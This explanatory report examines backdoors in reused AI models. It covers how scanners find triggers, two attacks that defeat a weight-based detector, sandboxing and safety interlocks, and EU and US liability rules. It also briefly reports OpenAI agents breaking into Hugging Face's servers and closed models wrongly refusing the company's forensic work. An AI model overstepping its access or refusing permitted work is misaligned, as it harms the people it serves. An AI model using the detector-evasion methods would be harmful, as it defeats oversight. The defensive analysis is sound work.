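For triggers that break into several tokens, Patronus searches a list of 7,000 words, so it could miss an invented string that isn't on the list. It would probably also miss a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by a word. A backdoor could also evade this kind of test by staying hidden until the user fine-tunes the encoder, as Jin and colleagues' image backdoor did. If someone did the same to a text encoder, the hospital would have to search again after fine-tuning it.

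The 98.3% figure is recall, so it shows how many backdoors Patronus found but not how many clean encoders a hospital would wrongly reject.

#### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method checks a suspect model without running it. It subtracts the trusted source model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless because any fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. The token rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

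The solution is to ask how unusual each score is compared with clean fine-tunes of the same source:

*z*(*t*) = (suspect's score for *t* − average clean score for *t*) / standard deviation of the clean scores for *t*

Suppose a common word scores 5.0 in the suspect model and averages 4.8 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its *z* is 0.5. A rare word that scores 2.0 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, has a *z* of 10, so it ranks much higher despite its lower raw score.

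For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method also worked on 12 of 14 models in which the attacker had left the early layers unchanged to avoid detection. After a correction for differences in training, the method flagged none of six clean models.

Khilar then built two attacks that defeated the method. In one, the attacker left more layers unchanged than the method examines and filled them with random noise, which reduced recovery to zero without weakening the backdoor. In the other, the attacker trained the model to keep the telltale score low. The method found neither of the two triggers hidden this way, and both backdoors still worked every time.

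The method also can't detect a backdoor inherited from the source model, because subtracting that model's weights removes the evidence. It suits a hospital that trusts Meta's Llama but not the unknown account that published a medical version of it. It can't be used to check whether Llama itself is sound. Khilar tested it only on a synthetic task and on models with well under a billion parameters, and notes that other weight-based methods have worked less well as models grow.

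New model designs may also give attackers new places to hide a backdoor. Help Net Security describes an attack called BadEngram, in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe altered the built-in memory that some newer models use. The changes affected about 0.02% of the model's parameters. Scanners designed for ordinary layers may not examine this memory.

No future scanner is likely to find every backdoor. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. Those proofs may not apply to an attacker who has to plant the backdoor through poisoned training data, which is how most of the backdoors in these experiments were made.

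### What a clean scan is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how common backdoors are. Nobody knows how common they are in models on public hubs, so the 1% here is an assumption, and it is probably too high for models from well-known publishers.

Let *p* be the share of models with a backdoor and *d* the share of backdoors that the scanner finds. If the scanner never flags a clean model, the chance that a model with a clean result has a backdoor is

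*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With *p* at 1% and Microsoft's detection rate of 36 in 41, this is about 0.12%, so a clean scan would reduce the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. But the detection rate applies only to backdoors like those in the test. The table shows the results of scanning 10,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, if the scanner can't detect any other kind of backdoor.

| Backdoors similar to those tested | Caught | Missed | Risk after a clean scan |
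|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 12 | 0.12% |
| Half | 44 | 56 | 0.56% |
| None | 0 | 100 | 1% |

The top row is more likely to describe a careless attacker, since a careful one can run a published scanner on the model before releasing it and keep changing the backdoor until the scanner no longer detects it. The bottom row may be more accurate for a hospital worried about a targeted attack.

A warning may also be less reliable than the test results suggest. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms, but the test included only 13 clean models, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Even a 5% rate would produce 495 false alarms among the 9,900 clean models, alongside 88 correct warnings, so only about 15% of warnings would be correct. After a warning, the hospital should therefore try the suspected trigger on its own notes, which is quick and can show whether the warning is correct.

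### Repairing a model

Fine-tuning on clean data is the repair that takes the least extra work, because most adopting organisations do it anyway. It doesn't reliably remove backdoors, especially if the attacker planned for it. Fine-tuning normally improves accuracy on the organisation's own task, but it usually weakens refusals and worsens performance on other tasks. Extra training to refuse harmful requests isn't a dependable repair either, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes in its discussion of earlier experiments.

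Pruning removes parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor. Fine-pruning, a well-known version, removes units that are nearly inactive on clean inputs, then briefly trains the model further. According to *SilentCall*, it requires the model's weights and some clean validation data.

How much accuracy is lost depends on whether the backdoor uses units that ordinary inputs don't need. Suppose the encoder in the hospital example produced a third number that was zero for ordinary notes and rose sharply when the planted string appeared. Setting that number to zero would disable the backdoor without reducing accuracy. But in the original example, the string acts through *a*, the number that also identifies routine notes. Setting *a* to zero would remove the backdoor, but it would also move routine notes from (1, 0) to (0, 0), where their score is exactly on the boundary, so the model could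 no longer recognise them.

Real backdoors can also be spread across a model. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In a 32-layer model, the first eight layers together were essential to the backdoor, but no four consecutive layers were. Removing the weights that contain a trace of the trigger therefore may not remove the backdoor.

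If the hospital has found a trigger, it can train the model to ignore that trigger. Patronus does this by adversarial training, which would move an urgent note with the planted string from (3, 0) back towards (0, 1). Zhao and colleagues report that this reduced attack success to about the level of a clean model, but any trigger that the search missed may keep working. Some methods don't require knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes one that trains a model to behave well while its internal activations are deliberately disturbed. This improved backdoor removal in the models tested, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in others.

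Starting again from a trusted source model is the most reliable repair. It removes everything the untrusted model added, including flaws nobody has found, but also anything useful. If the Oxfordshire team stopped trusting ClinicalBERT and went back to BERT, the source model's score on the test of medical inference would drop by 5.1 points. Going back only to BioBERT would lower it by 1.9 points. The loss on the hospital's own task could be smaller, because the hospital has its own labelled data.

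The team could repeat its own training run in minutes, but rebuilding the medical knowledge in ClinicalBERT would take weeks of computing. A large hospital group could afford that much computing, but a single clinic probably couldn't.

Restarting is also the best option for planted false facts and memorised records. Correcting a false fact can leave related decisions wrong, as Tian and Rizoiu found with capital cities. Fine-tuning can't prove that a patient's record is gone from a model, but a source model that was never trained on that record can't have memorised it. Restarting doesn't help if the poison is in the hospital's own training data, because the hospital would train the new model on the same data.

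After any repair, the hospital needs to repeat its tests of accuracy, refusals and known attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that in December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free suite of tests and corrective training based on the two companies' list of risks. A suite like this could show whether fine-tuning had weakened a model's refusals, but it would probably not reveal a backdoor, because its tests can't include a trigger that only the attacker knows.

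### Limiting what the system can do

To contain a reused model, an organisation assumes that the model may sometimes give the worst possible answer and designs the rest of the system to limit the harm. It can do this without finding the weakness. It also doesn't need the model's weights, so containment works for hosted services too.

Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to plant a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they ran the model in a coding agent and it encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. Running the agent in an isolated environment, with no access to credentials or outside servers, would have prevented the leak.

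Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend giving a model the fewest permissions it needs, restricting the form of the commands it can issue, and requiring a person to approve important ones. A legal search tool can have permission to read documents but not to e-mail them. A model that drafts hospital notes can have access to one patient's record at a time, so that a leak affects one patient instead of thousands.

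Software filters that inspect a model's inputs and outputs add another layer of defense, and they need neither the weights nor the training data. But *SilentCall* cites an attack in which an agent sent out a user's data through what looked like ordinary document searches, and two widely used filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, didn't stop it. Alber and colleagues built a filter for false medical statements, but it flagged more than half of harmless passages.

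Human approval works best when the reviewer has evidence independent of the model's output. A clinician who has examined the patient may notice that a draft note is wrong, while one who sees only the draft has little to compare it with and may approve it out of habit after hundreds of correct ones. It can also help to have reviewers make their own judgment first. A teacher who marks a sample of essays before seeing the model's grades will catch errors that a teacher who only confirms the grades would miss.

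Sometimes an organisation can limit harm by allowing the model to make only one kind of change. For example, a hospital could sort notes by its ordinary rules and let its classifier move them up the queue but not down. A backdoor that labelled urgent notes "routine" would then only deprive those patients of the model's benefit. An attacker could still push notes to the top and delay everyone else, so the hospital would also need to limit how many notes the model could promote.

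### A robot with an independent interlock

In a factory, a conventional safety controller can limit what a model does. Suppose a vision-language-action model directs a robot arm that packs metal parts. The arm has a separate safety controller with its own sensors and a direct connection to the motors' power supply. The controller follows a few fixed rules that the model's computer cannot change.

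One rule caps the arm's speed at 2 metres per second. Another cuts the power if a person crosses a boundary around the arm. To decide where to put the boundary, the engineers assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, that the system takes 0.5 seconds to detect them and stop the arm, and that someone can reach 0.2 metres past the sensor before it responds. The boundary must then be at least

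1.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0 metre

beyond the arm's furthest reach. These numbers are invented, and a real installation would need measured stopping times and a wider margin.

The speed cap also limits how far the arm can throw a part. Ignoring air resistance and bounces, an object released at speed *v* from height *h* lands at most

(*v* / *g*) √(*v*² + 2*gh*)

away, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. From a height of 1 metre, a part thrown at 2 metres per second lands within 0.99 metres, just inside the boundary. At 4 metres per second, it could travel 2.4 metres and hit someone outside.

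Suppose the model has a backdoor like the one Zhou, Wei and colleagues planted, and a certain cup appears in front of the camera.

| What the model commands | What the safety controller does | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Swing at 4 metres per second | Holds the speed to 2 | Damaged parts or equipment |
| Keep moving as a person approaches | Cuts the power | Lost production time |
| Put a part in the wrong box | Nothing, because the movement is allowed | A wrong delivery, unless a later inspection finds it |

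The controller keeps the model from hitting someone approaching from outside the boundary, even if the model fails every time the cup appears. It doesn't make the backdoor less likely to work. The calculation doesn't depend on what the model learned or who trained it, so it also covers ordinary mistakes and adversarial inputs.

The protection fails if the controller isn't independent. If the model's computer can change the speed limit over the factory network, the limit no longer constrains the model. If an LLM wrote the controller's program, the safety rules could contain a planted fault, like those in the *RTL-Breaker* circuits, which failed only for one rare combination of inputs. Engineers should write and test those rules separately.

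Cutting the power is also safe only because an arm is harmless when its brakes hold it still. Stopping a cooling pump or a ventilator could be more dangerous than letting it run. For such equipment, the conventional controller has to take over and keep the process within safe limits.

### Watching the system in use

Random checks are a poor way to find a rare fault. If a backdoor affects one note in 10,000 and a hospital reviews 1,000 notes at random, the chance of seeing even one affected note is

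1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The hospital would do better to review cases in which the model classified a note as routine but the patient later needed urgent care, and to look for anything unusual those notes had in common. This works only if the system logs the inputs, the outputs and the version of the model. Those logs contain patient data that the hospital must protect.

An organisation that has a model's weights can also monitor the model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers trained on activations could detect when experimental models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. This result may not hold for other model families, and an attacker who knows about the monitor could train the backdoor to avoid it.

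Thousands of similar queries from one account may be a sign of a privacy attack, in which someone tests which records were in the training data. The organisation can limit the number of queries, and it can return only a label instead of detailed scores so that each query gives the attacker less information. Neither measure helps if the attacker already has the weights. Differential privacy has to be applied earlier, during training.

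Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend monitoring the source model for new variants, repository changes and newly reported vulnerabilities. Retraining can take weeks, so they advise keeping controls that an organisation can change quickly, such as filters and access limits. A hospital that learns of a backdoor in BioBERT could use its bills of materials to find the affected classifiers. It could switch them off the same day and return to its ordinary procedures while it trains replacements, but only if staff can still do the work without the classifiers.

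## Who is responsible for an inherited weakness

When a hospital discovers that a classifier it bought contains a backdoor, someone has to warn other users, repair the model and compensate any patients who were harmed. These duties fall mainly on the supplier and the hospital. The developer of the original pretrained model knows the most about how it was trained, but often owes the supplier and hospital only documentation, and sometimes owes them nothing.

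The European Union's AI Act defines roles in this supply chain. An organisation that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name is a provider, and one that uses a system in its work is a deployer. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, also distinguishes fine-tuners from integrators, because the company that adapts a model may not be the one that builds it into a product. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's fixed roles suggest. For example, four groups in turn produced the Oxfordshire classifier, and each of the last three started from files that an earlier group had published.

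### What a source model's developer must disclose

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* gives providers of general-purpose AI models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The information for other companies must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties.

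The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of that information, including the model's intended tasks, size, licence and input format, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include security test results, a hash of the files or a search for backdoors. A provider that knew about a backdoor could hardly claim to have explained the model's limitations without mentioning it, but a provider that never searched for one would have no backdoor to disclose.

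These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Llama 3 and Qwen3 were released before then, so they fall under the 2027 deadline.

Many encoders are probably outside these rules altogether. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token the model reads. The larger version of BERT has 340 million weights and read about 130 billion tokens, counting repeats, so its training took about

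6 × (3.4 × 10⁸) × (1.3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations

This is less than 0.3% of the threshold, and BERT isn't designed to generate text. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, but an EU hospital that built a classifier like Oxfordshire's probably couldn't demand Article 53 documentation for BERT, BioBERT or ClinicalBERT.

### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to write the documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission explains that publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data behind it.

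A provider that publishes a model's weights qualifies for the exemption only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model and the provider doesn't charge for it. A licence limited to research doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to obtain separate permission. Meta's Llama licences have contained the second restriction, so Meta probably can't rely on the exemption for those models.

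The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also test them, manage the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and misuse.

The Act's reason for the exemption is that public weights and design information already make a model transparent. This is only partly true for inherited weaknesses. A supplier can search public weights for a backdoor but can't tell from them which documents the developer used to train the model or whether anyone tampered with those documents.

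### When fine-tuning makes the adapter a provider

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new model. The European Commission generally applies this rule only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

Suppose a developer trained a source model on 10 trillion tokens, and a supplier fine-tunes every weight on 1 billion tokens of clinical text. Because the number of weights is the same, the supplier uses about one ten-thousandth of the original computing. It would have to fine-tune on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to pass the threshold. Even then, it would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If a fine-tuner can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic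 risk.

The Commission chose this test to identify large changes in what a model can do, and it is a poor guide to security. ProjectDiscovery, for example, needed only one rented graphics processor to plant its backdoor. Someone who publishes a backdoored medical version of Qwen would almost certainly stay below the threshold and so would not have to give its users documentation under Article 53.

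A supplier can also become a provider without training anything. If the original developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU and the supplier builds it into a product sold there anyway, the European Commission treats the supplier as the model's provider.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### High-risk systems and Article 25

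The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to finished systems that it classes as high-risk. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* notes that publishing such a system as open source doesn't exempt it from these duties.

The European Commission's text of *Article 25* sets out who has these duties when several organisations are involved. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A school that set up a general-purpose chat assistant to grade exams could therefore take on a provider's duties. The assistant's original provider would then have to give the school technical documentation, a description of known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly stated, for example in its terms of service, that nobody may turn the assistant into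 a high-risk system. In that case, the school could have to meet a provider's duties with almost none of the information a provider would have.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of its components, including AI models. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the supplier will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The table combines this rule with Article 53.

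| Source model in a high-risk system | Documentation under Article 53 | Written agreement under Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-source encoder, such as ClinicalBERT | No | No |
| Open-source general-purpose model, such as Qwen3-8B | No, unless it has systemic risk | Yes |
| Closed general-purpose model | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is awkward because a supplier that downloads Qwen3-8B needs an agreement with Alibaba on what information Alibaba will provide, but Article 53 exempts Alibaba from preparing that information for companies that build on the model. The two companies may never have been in contact. A standard open-source licence is in writing but promises no information or help, so it probably doesn't meet the requirement.

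These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk duties, including Article 25, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also introduced fines for breaching the duties to cooperate and to sign an agreement. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

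| System | Treatment under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Essay grader | High-risk because of its use in education | 2 December 2027 |
| Clinical classifier that needs outside approval as a medical device | High-risk as a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in a factory robot | Mainly under the Machinery Regulation instead | Equivalent requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
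| Law firm's search tool | Not normally high-risk | None |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also lists education among the fields with the 2027 date. Software that sorts emergency patients is on the same list as education, so some clinical tools may face the earlier deadline.

The high-risk requirements do not apply to a system already on the market before its deadline unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A company could therefore start selling an essay grader to private schools in November 2027 and keep selling the same design indefinitely without meeting the requirements.

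### Duties in each sector

Each sector also has rules that apply whatever technology an organisation uses. These rules place duties on the organisation that holds the records or runs the machine, even though that organisation often can't see how a developer trained the source model.

The HIPAA Security Rule requires US hospitals, and suppliers that handle electronic patient records for them, to assess the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of those records. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded encoder on patient notes should therefore include the encoder in its assessment. The encoder's publisher never receives the notes, so HIPAA doesn't require it to answer the hospital's questions.

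FERPA, the US law on student records, lets a school share records with a contractor without parental consent under certain conditions. The contractor must do work that school staff would otherwise do, and the school must keep direct control over how the contractor uses and stores the records. That control is hard to guarantee if the contractor trains a model on pupils' essays. When the contract ends, the school can insist that the contractor delete the files, but it can't reliably check whether the model has memorised parts of them. FERPA also doesn't address a pupil who uses a trigger to get a better grade, because nobody has disclosed a record.

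The main guidance for American lawyers is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024. It advises them to understand the benefits and risks of the AI tools they use, though they needn't become experts. It also advises them to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion isn't binding, but state bars may follow it when they apply their own rules. A lawyer couldn't tell from a model's licence whether someone had altered the model to leak its fine-tuning data.

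Manufacturers of industrial software and connected equipment have more specific duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. They must check the security of components they get from others, including free open-source ones. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. According to the European Parliament and Council, products that meet this law's security requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's where the two overlap. It is less clear how manufacturers should check a model's weights, since a backdoor isn't a coding error they can look up in a vulnerability database.

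Factories that use such equipment also have voluntary guidance. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to ask vendors what AI their products contain, keep people in charge of important decisions and have a safe way to keep operating if the AI fails. They also warn against relying on LLMs for safety decisions. An operator can follow most of this advice without knowing anything about the source model's training.

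### What open-weight licences disclaim

Most open-weight licences include no guarantee of security. Google released BERT and Alibaba released Qwen3-8B under the Apache 2.0 licence. Under this licence, the model is provided "as is", with no guarantee that it is fit for a particular purpose, and contributors aren't liable for damage it causes unless the law requires otherwise or they have agreed in writing. Meta's Llama licences contain similar disclaimers. The terms of hosted services usually limit the provider's liability too, but large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

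A disclaimer mainly affects claims by the person who accepted the licence. It doesn't bind a patient who has never heard of the model, and it doesn't cancel a company's duties to regulators. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce disclaimers of liability for deliberate harm. An "as is" clause would probably give little protection to a publisher who planted a backdoor, but the victim would first have to identify the publisher.

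### A backdoored encoder in a clinical product

Suppose a supplier downloads a free medical encoder, fine-tunes it to mark clinical notes as urgent or routine, and sells the classifier to hospitals in the United States and the EU. A researcher then discovers that a trigger planted in the encoder makes the classifier mark urgent notes as routine. At one hospital, somebody has already used the trigger, and a patient was harmed because treatment came too late.

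#### Who must notify

In the United States, HIPAA's notification rule covers improper access to or disclosure of patient data. A false "routine" label is neither, so the rule might not require anyone to tell the patient. If the attack had also leaked notes, the supplier would have to tell the hospital within 60 days of discovering the breach, and the hospital would normally have 60 days to tell the patients.

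In the EU, a classifier like this would probably count as a medical device. The supplier would have to report the incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if the patient had died. This duty also covers faults that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The supplier would also have to warn the other hospitals that use its product.

Neither set of rules requires the supplier to warn other companies that built products on the same encoder. The supplier could report the backdoor to the model hub, but the report might not reach companies that had already downloaded the encoder.

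#### Who must repair the model

The supplier is responsible for the finished product, so it has to repair the classifier. A typical licence does not require the encoder's publisher to help, and the publisher might be the attacker. In the meantime, each hospital can switch the classifier off.

From August 2028, EU law could discourage suppliers from making the most reliable repair, which is to start again from a trusted encoder. If a product was on the market before then, replacing its encoder might count as a significant design change, which would end its exemption and subject it to all the high-risk duties. The supplier would then have a reason to patch the backdoored encoder instead. A regulator might well decide that a security repair shouldn't end the exemption, but the European Parliament and Council left the meaning of "significant" open.

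#### Who must pay

The person who planted the backdoor is the most to blame, but is unlikely to be found or to be able to pay. The AI Act doesn't settle who must compensate the patient, and the Commission says that its guidelines on general-purpose models don't apply to liability law.

In the EU, the patient would probably sue the supplier under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The supplier can't reduce its liability to the patient by arguing that an attacker exploited the defect. Someone who shared the encoder for free, outside any commercial activity, isn't liable under the directive, but a company that builds a free component into its product is.

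The supplier's best defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The supplier could cite the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable and the gaps in every published scanner. The patient's lawyers could reply that Patronus was available and had found nearly all the backdoors in its tests. It is uncertain how a court would decide, and some EU countries don't have to allow the defence.

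The patient must also show that the backdoor caused the delay. In the earlier example of a hospital classifier, the backdoor accounted for about 92 of every 95 errors on urgent notes with the trigger, which would be strong evidence. But the patient could use it only if the hospital had kept the original note and a record of which model version had read it. When such proof is excessively difficult, the directive lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if either is likely.

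In the United States, the outcome would depend mostly on state law. The patient could claim that the supplier sold a defective product or that the supplier or hospital was negligent. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A negligence claim would depend on what checks a reasonable hospital or supplier makes before using a downloaded model, and there is no settled standard. A hospital that had documented its checks and kept a clinician involved would be in a stronger position than one that had let the classifier decide alone.

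Whoever compensates the patient may try to recover the money from someone else. The hospital can claim against the supplier if their contract covers AI components. The supplier has only the pretrained model's licence, which disclaims liability, so it will probably bear most of the cost unless it has insurance for this kind of loss.

### The dispute over open and closed models

Critics argue that open-weight models leave users with work that the provider of a closed model would do for them. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on an open-weight model "effectively meaningless", because anyone who has the weights can bypass them. According to Help Net Security, the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance makes the milder point that closed models frequently come with guardrails and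 security monitoring, whereas open-weight ones are often distributed as bare files. A developer also can't update every copy of an open-weight model. If Alibaba found a fault in Qwen3-8B, it could publish a corrected version, but each hospital using the model would have to notice and install it.

Supporters of open weights stress that users can inspect and control what they run. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They acknowledged that the models carry "real and distinct risks", but said that openness lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied a few days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Commercial interests may influence both sides, since Anthropic sells access to closed models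 and NVIDIA sells the processors that companies use to run open ones.

Hugging Face's experience in the same month supports the case for local control. OpenAI's agents had broken into its servers, and its investigators needed to analyze what the agents left behind. CBS News reports that advanced closed models blocked this work because their safety guardrails misclassified it as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead.

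Open weights give an organisation a clear advantage in dealing with inherited weaknesses, if it has the staff to use them. The backdoor scanners described earlier all need the weights. A hospital with its own copy can also keep using the exact version it tested and keep patient notes on its own network. Customers of a hosted service have to trust the provider to check for backdoors, keep the version unchanged and protect their data. But public weights also help attackers, who can use them to prepare adversarial inputs or work out which records were in the fine-tuning data. Researchers at the security company F5, quoted by Help Net Security, also note that most developers of the Chinese open-weight models they studied don't disclose their training data.

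A small school with no security staff would gain little from open weights, because it couldn't examine them. It would probably do better with a supplier or hosted service that agrees in writing to report weaknesses, repair them and pay for the damage they cause. A large hospital group could reasonably choose an open-weight model and check it for weaknesses itself, as long as it budgets for the checks and accepts that it may have nobody to sue if they miss something.
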